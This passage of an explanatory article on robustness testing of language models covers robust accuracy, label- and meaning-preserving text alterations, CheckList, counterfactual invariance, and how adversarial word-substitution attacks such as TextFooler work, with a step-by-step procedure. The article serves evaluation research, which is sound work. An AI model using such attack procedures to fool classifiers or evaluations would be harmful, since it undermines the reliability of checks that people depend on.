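# Natural robustness of language models, and the assumption that altered test texts keep their label and meaning

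## What robustness and distribution shift mean for a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and then produces text, or an answer about a text, in response to a user's input. It is robust if it still answers correctly when its inputs differ from those it was trained on or first tested on. Inputs differ constantly in ordinary use, because people misspell words, ask the same question in many ways, write in dialect, revise their earlier writing, and bring up subjects that were rare in the training data.

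Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is a small task that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The review "the movie was good" is an input, written x. Its gold label, written y, is the answer that counts as correct, here "positive", which human annotators normally set. The answer that the model, f, gives is its prediction, written f(x). A benchmark is a fixed collection of inputs with gold labels, and a model's accuracy on it is the share of predictions that match the gold labels.

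The film reviews in a model's training data come from a larger pool of reviews, which may be long, written by amateurs, and mostly about American films. The training distribution, D, describes which texts appear in that pool, how often, and with which labels. If the model later receives tweets about films, those texts come from another distribution, D′, and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that classifiers do poorly even under the smaller shift between film reviews by experts and lengthy ones by laymen.

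### Robust accuracy

Researchers have defined robustness in many ways. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of the field, reduce most of them to one scheme. A model trains on pairs (x, y) from D. Researchers then test it on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′ and report its robust accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim \mathcal{D}'}\,[\,f(x')=y'\,]$$

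The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E is the average over D′. For example, a model that classifies 83 of 100 tweets correctly has an estimated robust accuracy of 0.83.

In the formula, y′ is the correct answer to the new text, which may differ from y, the correct answer to the old text. Many tests alter an existing review and keep its old label, which substitutes y for y′. This is sound only if the alteration did not change the correct answer.

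Shifts also differ in which part of the distribution changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes et al., 2022) splits a distribution into two factors, the probability of each input, p(x), and the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x). If only p(x) changes, the model sees new kinds of text, but the relation between texts and labels stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and most robustness tests are meant to measure its effects. If p(y|x) changes, the same words can require a different label. The paper's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. It would be odd to call a model fragile for misreading the phrase in one kind of review if it had learned it from the other and nothing indicated which product was meant.

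The scheme is hard to apply to today's large models because D is often unknown. Developers seldom publish all of their training data, and Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking. An altered review may be no further from a model's training text than the original was. Researchers therefore usually compare results on the altered data with results on the original benchmark, which they use in place of D in the formula.

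The formula also requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong, which is easy with two labels. When the model writes a summary, both f(x′) and y′ are free text. Wang and colleagues regard robustness as less well defined in this case because there is no reliable measure of whether the two match.

They sort the literature by how researchers obtain D′. Some researchers create it synthetically by perturbing existing inputs (swapping letters, replacing words, paraphrasing sentences or adding a distracting sentence). Others use naturally occurring differences, which come from grammatical errors, dialects, speakers and languages, or from a newly collected dataset for the same task. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a researcher can take a natural collection of reviews and put all the long ones in the test set, so that the texts are natural but the split is artificial.

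### Accuracy, drop and consistency

Papers on robustness report at least three quantities, and a claim that a model "is robust" may be based on any of them. The first is the robust accuracy just defined. The second is the drop, which is the accuracy on the original data minus the accuracy on the altered data. The third is consistency, the share of examples for which the model gives the same answer to every version, whether or not that answer is correct.

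An example with ten invented reviews shows how they differ. Suppose someone rewrites each review slightly without changing its verdict, and three models classify both versions as positive (+) or negative (−). Each cell below gives a model's answer to the original, followed by its answer to the altered text.

| Review | Gold label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + + | + + | + + |
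| 2 | + | + + | + + | + + |
| 3 | + | + + | + + | + − |
| 4 | + | + + | + + | − + |
| 5 | + | + − | + + | − + |
| 6 | − | − − | + + | − − |
| 7 | − | − − | + + | − − |
| 8 | − | − − | + + | − + |
| 9 | − | − − | + + | − + |
| 10 | − | − + | + + | + − |
| Correct on originals | | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Correct on altered texts | | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Drop | | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answer twice | | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Model A has the largest drop in accuracy of the three, but it is still the best choice for classifying reviews correctly. Model B answers "positive" to every review, so its accuracy doesn't drop and its answers never change when the reviews are altered, but it is useless as a classifier. Model C looks stable because its accuracy is the same before and after alteration, but it changed its answer on six out of ten reviews. Three answers went from wrong to right, and three went from right to wrong.

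Model B has a counterpart in real experiments. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked models to fill the blank in sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...", and counted how often the two wordings got the same answer. They included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact, which was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a widely used model of the time, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate, and it got only 29.5% of the facts right under every wording. This last measure is the strictest because it requires answers to be both correct and consistent.

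Papers also calculate the drop in different ways. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, report the change relative to the original score, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%, not 10 points. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the original ones and cap the result at 1. On the ten reviews, Model A would score 0.8 and Models B and C would score 1. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure the fall from the unaltered benchmark to the most damaging alteration in each group, which is harsher than averaging over the alterations.

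"Consistency" is an even less settled word. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean that an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, behaves alike when it runs the identical task several times. They treat behavior under rewording as part of robustness. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, uses the word for stability over time, requiring high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, combine performance, consistency and reliability into one definition of robustness, with adjustable weights. A reader who sees only the combined score cannot tell Model A from Model B. In what follows, consistency means that a model gives the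 same answer to different versions of a text.

### From images to text

The practice of testing a model with slightly altered inputs came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from the expectation that a small change "cannot change the object category of an image". They then searched for tiny changes that would raise a network's error as far as possible, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Their examples include pictures that the network first classed correctly and then classed as ostriches after changes that a viewer can hardly see.

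*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network. Part of what a network computes is a weighted sum over its inputs. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. The total change can therefore be large when there are many pixels, even though each one moves by only ε. With 100,000 pixels, an average weight size of 1 and an ε of 0.007, the sum grows by 700. The paper's best-known demonstration used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

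The gold label of an altered picture is rarely in doubt. If no viewer can see the change, the correct answer stays the same, and a tester can confirm with arithmetic that the change was small enough.

Even the smallest change to a text, altering one character, is visible to a reader. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, and add that words are separate units with nothing in between and that replacing one can overturn the meaning of a whole document. Their method swaps words for near-synonyms. In one negative film review, it changed "terrible" acting and a "terrible" plot to "horrific" ones and made a few similar swaps, and the classifier went from "negative" with 78.0% confidence to "positive" with 59.8%. A reader with both versions can point to every edit, but the example works because the reviewer plainly still hates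 the film.

The image approach can be applied to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts words, by requiring the model's answer to stay the same everywhere within a small distance of the original embedding. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) argues that this has several problems. Almost every point within that distance corresponds to no word. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar embeddings, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours, and a model that treated them alike would meet the requirement but fail the task. A model that handles every one-word substitution, such as those that turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which means much the same. The requirement, f(x) = f(x′) for all nearby x′, also does not include the gold label, so Model B would satisfy it everywhere.

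Researchers have therefore settled on two replacements for "small": the altered text should keep the same meaning, or it should keep the same correct answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) accept that two different texts are never indistinguishable. They list requirements a tester may impose instead, depending on the purpose: that the text keeps its meaning, that it stays grammatical, that it shares most of its characters with the original, or that a reader would not suspect tampering. Character overlap can be computed, but someone has to judge whether the meaning is the same or build a program that approximates that judgement. Much of the dispute over how fragile language models are is about how well researchers have done this.

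### Natural changes and deliberate attacks

A change counts as natural here if it arises from how people write, revise or speak and not from a tester's procedure. Wu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they replace passages in reading-comprehension benchmarks with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Volunteer editors made those changes with no language model in mind. Typing errors, dialect, and shifts from one subject or kind of writing to another also count as natural.

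"Natural" describes where a change came from. A natural change can still be severe or alter what the text says. Wikipedia's history contains vandalism, and an honest correction of a date can change the answer to a question. The border between natural and synthetic changes is also not always sharp. In an earlier study of machine translation, which Wu and colleagues describe, Belinkov and Bisk collected spelling mistakes that people had really made, then used a program to replace every word that had a misspelling on the list. Each error is authentic, but hardly anyone writes a sentence with so many. A paraphrase by a language model is synthetic because of where it came from, however fluent it is.

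Resistance to deliberate attacks has to be measured separately from robust accuracy, which is an average over the texts that turn up in D′. An attacker tries one version of a text after another on the model and keeps whichever causes an error. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of all possible rewordings of every review. A user who happens to write one of them gets a wrong answer one time in a hundred, but an attacker who can try 1,000 random rewordings of each review will almost always find one that the model gets wrong.

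In their first experiments, on images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still got 51% of them right. Distortions that they had searched for, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to zero. Alzantot and colleagues similarly searched for harmful rewordings in their attack on a film-review classifier. Their reported 97% success rate means that the search found at least one such rewording within its limits for 97% of the reviews they tried. It does not measure how often an ordinary rewording would do harm.

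Some synthetic perturbations are not attacks, although Wang and colleagues discuss synthetic perturbations under that heading. A program that misspells words at random, without consulting the model, samples from a distribution much as natural variation does, but the distribution is artificial. Attacks matter when someone could gain from a model's mistake. Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and accidental faults, so they exclude attacks from their measurements.

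Only experiments can show whether success on synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested this for images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that the usual synthetic measures at most weakly predicted how a model performed on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that few people had studied the question for text.

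## Why tests assume that the label and the meaning stay the same

Testers usually reuse the original label for an altered text because that takes the least work. If a film review was negative before a program misspelled a word in it, it is presumably still negative afterwards. The program can misspell a word in every review of a benchmark within seconds, and no one has to label the altered reviews.

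New annotation is slow by comparison. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 kinds of alteration to samples from four datasets. This produced 178,180 distinct groups, each with an original text and at least one altered version. The experiment did not require annotating these groups, but if three annotators had each spent half a minute on every group, the work would have taken about 4,450 hours, more than two years for one person working full time.

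The method that Cho and colleagues used comes from software engineering. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. A tester may still know how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7.31 and −7.31. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a single such relation can yield millions of tests without any labels. For language models the most common relation is that the answer should stay the same: if x′ is a paraphrase of x, then f(x′) should equal f(x).

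A test can compare the model's answer to the altered text, f(x′), with the original gold label y, or it can compare the model's answers to the two texts, which requires no label. Both comparisons are sound only if the alteration did not change the correct answer. The second also misses mistakes that the model repeats on both texts. When Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, about 27% of the groups passed even though the model had answered the original text wrongly.

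The relation follows from arithmetic when the inputs are numbers, but with language it rests on a guess about what an edit does to a text. One of Cho and colleagues' programs, which imitates spelling mistakes, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a human reader might not understand the result either. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 apparent failures by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults of the models. Bad alterations were the most common cause of the false alarms.

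Some researchers state the assumption openly. *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that grade each step of a mathematical solution, says the study's validity depends on the alterations not changing the correctness labels. Three annotators checked 500 of its roughly 5,000 altered solutions. Checking a sample is a common compromise between trusting every carried-over label and paying for new ones.

### Two assumptions and four combinations

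With y again the gold label of the original text x, and y′ the correct answer to the altered text x′, an alteration is label-preserving if

$$y' = y$$

and meaning-preserving if

$$m(x') = m(x)$$

where m(x) stands for what the text x says. As Wang and colleagues note in their survey, the first condition concerns the answers and the second concerns the pair of texts. One can judge whether two sentences mean the same without knowing what the test is about. Judging whether the correct answer is the same requires knowing the question.

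Neither condition implies the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | "What's the tallest building?" becomes "What's the highest building?" Task: answer the question. | "Why" becomes "wherefore". Task: decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. |
| **Meaning changes** | Someone adds an irrelevant sentence to a passage. Task: answer a question about the passage. | "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!" Task: decide whether a review is positive or negative. |

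Morris and colleagues give the example of "wherefore", an old word that means the same as "why" but is evidence of when a passage was written. The label can also change while the meaning stays the same in tasks such as identifying a dialect, checking grammar or counting words, because the answer depends on the form of the text. If the label y depends only on the meaning m(x) of a text x, then y = g(m(x)) for some rule g, so two texts with the same meaning must have the same label.

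The reverse doesn't follow even for such tasks, because texts with different meanings can share a label. When film reviews have only two possible labels, a reviewer can change the plot summary, the actors' names and most of the complaints without changing the label. With finer labels, fewer changes leave the label the same. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a sentiment score, though both words are plainly positive.

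In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) chose alterations that change the meaning and keep the label. They rejected paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and reliable paraphrases were hard to generate. Instead, they added a sentence to the end of a Wikipedia passage. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage was John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

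The procedure is designed to keep the original answer correct. A program changes words in the question, for instance "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then combines the changed question with a fake answer to make a statement. The statement answers a different question, so it should not contradict the original answer. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others remove sentences that are still ungrammatical or do contradict the answer. Jia and Liang call an example valid if a human would judge its answer correct for the altered passage and question. This criterion does not require the meaning to stay the same.

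When Jia and Liang used whichever approved sentence harmed each model most, the average F1 score of sixteen models, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People also lost 13.1 points under this procedure, but much of that came from ordinary slips, since taking the worst of up to five results picks out any slip. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The original answers therefore seem to have stayed mostly right, although the added sentences gave every passage new content.

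The two kinds of test also reveal different faults, and calling both "fragility" obscures what a developer would have to fix. A model that changes its answer after a faithful paraphrase is too sensitive, because it treats two equivalent texts as different. Jia and Liang call nearly the opposite problem overstability. The models they tested failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

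Many papers require an altered text to keep its meaning, even when the test only needs the correct answer to stay the same. Morris and colleagues explain that, in attacks, researchers preserve the meaning to make sure that the correct output doesn't change. Checking the meaning is also more practical, because a tester can use one similarity program for sentiment, question answering and any other task, whereas a check on the label has to be designed for each task.

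Recent papers often describe a condition on the label as if it were a condition on meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues call an alteration "semantics-preserving" if it leaves the expected gold answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces all the names in school mathematics problems and calls the results "meaning-preserving". But changing Anna's apples to Omar's changes what the problem is about, even though the answer stays the same.

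Whether an alteration passes can depend on the criterion. Some of Romanou and colleagues' alterations add a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt. Across all their alterations, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the crucial information. Tran (2026) includes similar additions in *perturber*, a software catalogue of 68 text alterations, but asked a language model whether the original and altered texts meant the same. The additions scored low, and Tran thinks the judge reasonably read them as changing the message. The two results are compatible, because writing "I'm really eager to know" before a question adds something to the message without changing the answer.

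Sometimes an alteration can plausibly preserve only the label, not the meaning. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) puts a false health claim in front of a prompt, and defines its alterations as preserving the task and the true label. Adding the claim changes the message's meaning, but whether it changes the label depends on the task. The claim doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question about vaccines, but it would reverse the answer if the model had to decide whether the whole message contained misinformation.

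### The three kinds of test in CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for testing language models that incorporates metamorphic testing. A user fills in a table whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are three kinds of test. Each kind relies on a different assumption about the label.

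A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new examples with known labels. A test writer can take a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", fill the slots from word lists, and mark every resulting sentence as negative. Neither of the two assumptions applies, because there is no original text, but the test writer still assumes that the label holds for every combination of words. In one such test, with sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 100%, 90.4% and 100% of the time.

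An invariance test alters a text and expects the same prediction, so it requires only that the label stay the same (y′ = y). In a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, Ribeiro and colleagues changed "Cuba" to "Canada". The customer now wants a different route but is no more or less friendly. Replacing place names like this changed the predictions of Google's service in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%, counting only cases where the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1.

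In a directional expectation test, the tester predicts how the answer should change. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the tweet should not become more positive. Writing s for the model's sentiment score, and allowing the tolerance of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the condition is

$$s(x') \le s(x) + 0.1$$

The tester can check this without knowing the correct score for either tweet. When Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases to tweets, Google's service broke the condition in 34.6% of cases.

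A directional test can also specify the new label. Suppose the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but not if "Turkey" replaces "England" in only the second question. If a tester replaces a name in both questions, CheckList treats the pair as an invariance test and expects the old answer. The same substitution can therefore keep or reverse the label depending on where the tester makes it, and a list of "safe" edits is of little use unless it specifies the task.

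None of the three kinds of test requires the meaning to stay the same. The list of abilities and the templates also save a lot of labour. In a two-hour experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people to test a model with minimum functionality tests. Those working unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average, with 7.3 examples in each, while those who had the list and the templates wrote 13.5 tests, with 198 examples in each. However, a mistaken assumption about a template carries over to the many examples made from it.

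Testers still use invariance and directional tests on current models. *MAWILE* (2026) applies them to language models that grade other models' output, and repeats the unaltered item as a control. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 6.0% of its judgements after edits that were supposed to keep the meaning, and 2.3% when it judged the same item again. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. In the same setting, the model's judgements moved in the expected direction on 62.9% of the directional edits.

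### A causal account of what should not matter

Expecting the same verdict for Cuba and Canada presupposes that places do not determine a customer's attitude. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put this kind of expectation into the language of cause and effect. Let Z be a property that should not influence the model's answer, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a review's star rating. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and everything else had been the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

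$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z′, except in cases with probability zero. Swapping "Adam Sandler" for "Hugh Grant" in a review is an attempt to produce such a pair, since one actor suggests comedy and the other romance.

The definition concerns only the model's predictions. Veitch and colleagues show that whether the correct label would also stay the same depends on how the labels came about. Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and Z is the reviewer's attitude to the product. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A change in attitude would then change the correct label by changing the text, even if attitude should not matter in itself.

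Veitch and colleagues therefore divide a text into a part that Z does not influence, a part that does not influence the label, and a remainder that Z influences and that influences the label. A counterfactually invariant model can use only the first part. If the remainder carries real information, as with the detailed reviews, choosing invariance makes the model less accurate, because it cannot use information that would help it everywhere.

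The condition that a counterfactually invariant model must meet also depends on the direction of causation. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label. In this case, if an unobserved common cause links Z and the label, the model's predictions must be independent of Z across all reviews. With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the predictions must be independent of Z among reviews with the same label. Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other.

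In one experiment, they attached meaningless marks to the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, so that the marks correlated with the rating, and then switched the marks. With the penalty that fitted the direction of causation, the model changed its answer on 1.4% of the reviews. With the wrong penalty, it changed its answer on at least 2.8%. In another experiment, on reviews without artificial marks, the wrong penalty made a model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than before.

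To apply this account, a tester needs to know which property is irrelevant, whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and why the property and the label are correlated in the data. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is "spurious" for the use in question. In their example, using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

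The tester also has to produce X(z′), which is harder than editing a word. A customer who disliked a pair of shoes would have written a different review. Replacing "great" with "bad" may give "Bad shoes, I wear them every day", which hardly anyone would write. Statistics on unaltered texts cannot show that a model is counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that a model can satisfy the independence conditions and still be far from invariant in this sense. Testers therefore still need altered pairs, and someone has to judge whether each pair differs only in what should not matter.

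### What a false assumption does to the score

A short calculation shows how much damage wrong carried-over labels can do. The figures below follow from simple assumptions and are not experimental findings.

Take a task with two labels, and suppose that a share v of the altered texts is valid, meaning that the old label is still correct. For the remaining 1 − v the other label is now correct. The model answers correctly on a share a of the valid texts and gives the new correct label on a share b of the invalid ones. The tester, who assumes that nothing has changed, marks an answer right if it matches the old label. On valid texts the model earns this mark at the rate a. On invalid texts it earns it only by being wrong, at the rate 1 − b. The measured accuracy is therefore

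$$M = va + (1-v)(1-b)$$

whereas the true accuracy is va + (1 − v)b.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites a validity as low as 65.5% for one earlier method of altering texts. With v = 0.655 and a = b = 0.95, the measured accuracy is 0.622 + 0.017, or about 0.64. A tester would report a fall from 95% to 64%, even though the model was right 95% of the time on both the original and the altered texts.

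The same quantities give the share of apparent failures that are really errors of the test. Apparent failures come from two sources: invalid texts that the model answered correctly, (1 − v)b, and valid texts that it got wrong, v(1 − a). The share that comes from the first source is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,b}{(1-v)\,b + v(1-a)}$$

The table gives this share for three levels of accuracy, with a = b throughout.

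| Share of altered texts that are valid | Model 80% accurate | Model 95% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 97% | 11% | 37% | 75% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% | 92% |
| 65.5% | 68% | 91% | 98% |

A small share of invalid items matters more as models improve, because better models make fewer real mistakes while the number of errors in the test stays the same. When a = b, half of the apparent failures are errors in the test if the model's accuracy equals the valid share, and more than half are if its accuracy is higher. A benchmark in which 97% of the carried-over labels are right may have been adequate for the models of 2018, but most of the failures it reports for a model that is 99% accurate would be false.

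Invalid texts can also make a test rank models in the wrong order. Suppose v = 0.9 and two models are both 95% accurate on valid texts. When an edit changes the correct answer, the first model usually gives the new answer (b = 0.95), while the second usually repeats its old one (b = 0.2). The first scores 0.86 and the second 0.935, although their true accuracies are 0.95 and 0.875. The tester would call the second model more robust because repeating its old answer on invalid texts raises its score.

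Attacks make the problem worse because they select texts that change the model's answer, and the easiest way to change an accurate model's answer is to change which answer is correct. If 90% of the candidate texts are valid and the model is 95% accurate on both valid and invalid texts, 68% of the candidates that change its answer are invalid. An alteration method that looks fairly safe on a random sample can therefore produce a set of "successful attacks" that are mostly mislabeled.

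The calculation leaves out two cases. Some altered texts have no clear correct label. When there are more than two labels, a model can also mislabel an invalid text without choosing the original label, which lowers its measured score further.

Audits of real benchmarks have found such effects. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) examined the reworded problems in MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark, and found four incorrect paraphrases in 129 groups (3.1%). Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, so the flawed items must have lowered its rivals' scores more than its own.

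In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in unaltered tests. They re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks, including many on which leading models already scored near the top. For most of these benchmarks, wrong labels and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But some failures were real. Given a sentence about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", several leading models of the time could not tell whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Even when most failures on a test are probably false, someone still has to look at the examples to find out which ones are.

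## How test texts are altered, and where the alteration changes the meaning

The way a tester alters texts largely determines how many of the original labels become wrong. Most tests change characters, replace words, paraphrase the text with a language model, add material that should be irrelevant, or change the format and spacing.

### Changing characters

A program that changes characters replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps some of the letters in a text, at a given error rate. *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (2024) describes one that picks the letters at random. The program that Romanou and colleagues use gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error by default, but does not change equations.

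Most of these errors produce a non-word that readers can repair, such as "recieve". An error that produces another real word can change the meaning without looking like a mistake. For example, changing one letter turns "The drug is now recommended for children" into "The drug is not recommended for children". Other real-word errors leave the meaning clear to readers. One program in Tran's catalogue swaps words that people often confuse, and it changed "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" to "Which off the following...". A reader would still choose wind, but a model that had chosen wind for the original question switched to snow.

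Changing capitals can change the meaning even though every letter stays the same. Capitals distinguish "US" from "us" and "WHO" from "who", so "WHO TOLD US TO WEAR MASKS?" could be about the World Health Organization and the United States. The catalogue also includes dropping apostrophes, which turns "we'll" into "well".

A few character changes are invisible to readers. A program can replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert zero-width spaces. The meaning stays the same for a human reader, but the model receives different input. Tran counts these among the changes a real user could produce, which seems generous, since hardly anyone types a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident.

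### Replacing words

To replace words automatically, a program needs a list of candidates for each word, filters that reject bad candidates, and a rule for choosing which word to replace. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe an influential procedure, TextFooler, which works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the model is 96% confident that a review is negative, and 70% confident without the word "terrible", then "terrible" scores 0.26. A word scores extra if deleting it changes the model's answer. Ignore words such as "the" and "when".
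2. Take the highest-scoring word and list the 50 nearest words in an embedding built for finding synonyms.
3. Reject candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text. A second model, a sentence encoder, converts the original and altered passages into lists of numbers. Reject the candidate if the two lists are not similar enough.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the passages most similar, and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

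On short film reviews, this procedure reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words on average. However, because of the ranking in step 1, the program targets the words on which the verdict depends. A poor synonym for "terrible" is much more likely to change the correct answer than a poor synonym for "Tuesday".

Other attacks take their candidate words from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, or from BERT. Some blank out the original word and let BERT fill the gap, while others give BERT the complete sentence and take its most probable words for that position. A word that BERT proposes usually suits the sentence, but "The film was ..." can continue with "good" as easily as "bad". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that a word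 can fit the context without keeping the meaning, and estimate from human ratings that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied did not keep it.

### Which words the programs chose

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the candidate words. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend". In "The travel agent recommends not to travel amid the pandemic", it means to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". A program that pools these lists can change the review to "I highly urge it".

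Chiang and Lee examined the word replacements in 4,140 news items that a WordNet-based attack called PWWS had altered until BERT assigned them to the wrong topic. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75.4%, or nearly five per item, were synonyms for a different sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. In one item, a scientist had analyzed the blood of a poisoned presidential candidate, and the attack changed "blood" to "lineage".

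The other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the same news collection and used three methods to generate 30 candidates for each word. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each category on average.

| Source of the candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Form of the same word | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
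| Nearest words in the embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT fills a blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT sees the whole sentence | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

For "team", in a headline about rocket builders, the embedding offered "squad", but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore".

These counts depend on WordNet and on a program that predicts which sense of a word a sentence uses, and both are sometimes wrong. Some of the words under "anything else" may be acceptable replacements that WordNet doesn't list. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them, but the examples they print suggest that few are acceptable.

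The counts also concern meaning, so the share of wrong-sense replacements is not the share of wrong labels. BERT's task was to sort news by topic. In one item, TextFooler changed "arthritis" to "bursitis" and "Singapore" to "Malaysia", which makes the report false but would hardly change its topic. Other items make so little sense after the changes that a reader might struggle to name any topic. For example, "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" became "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

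### Why the filters let bad replacements through

A bad list of candidates would do little harm if the filters worked. Chiang and Lee tested the three common kinds.

One filter requires the old and new words to be close together in the embedding. One test measured how well closeness separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Closeness separated them very well from antonyms (0.980), which the embedding's designers had deliberately pushed apart, and from random words (0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones). It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. The embedding has a single entry for "recommend", covering all its senses, so it cannot indicate which sense a sentence needs. Closeness scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, worse than guessing, because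 these forms are often closer to the original word than its true synonyms are.

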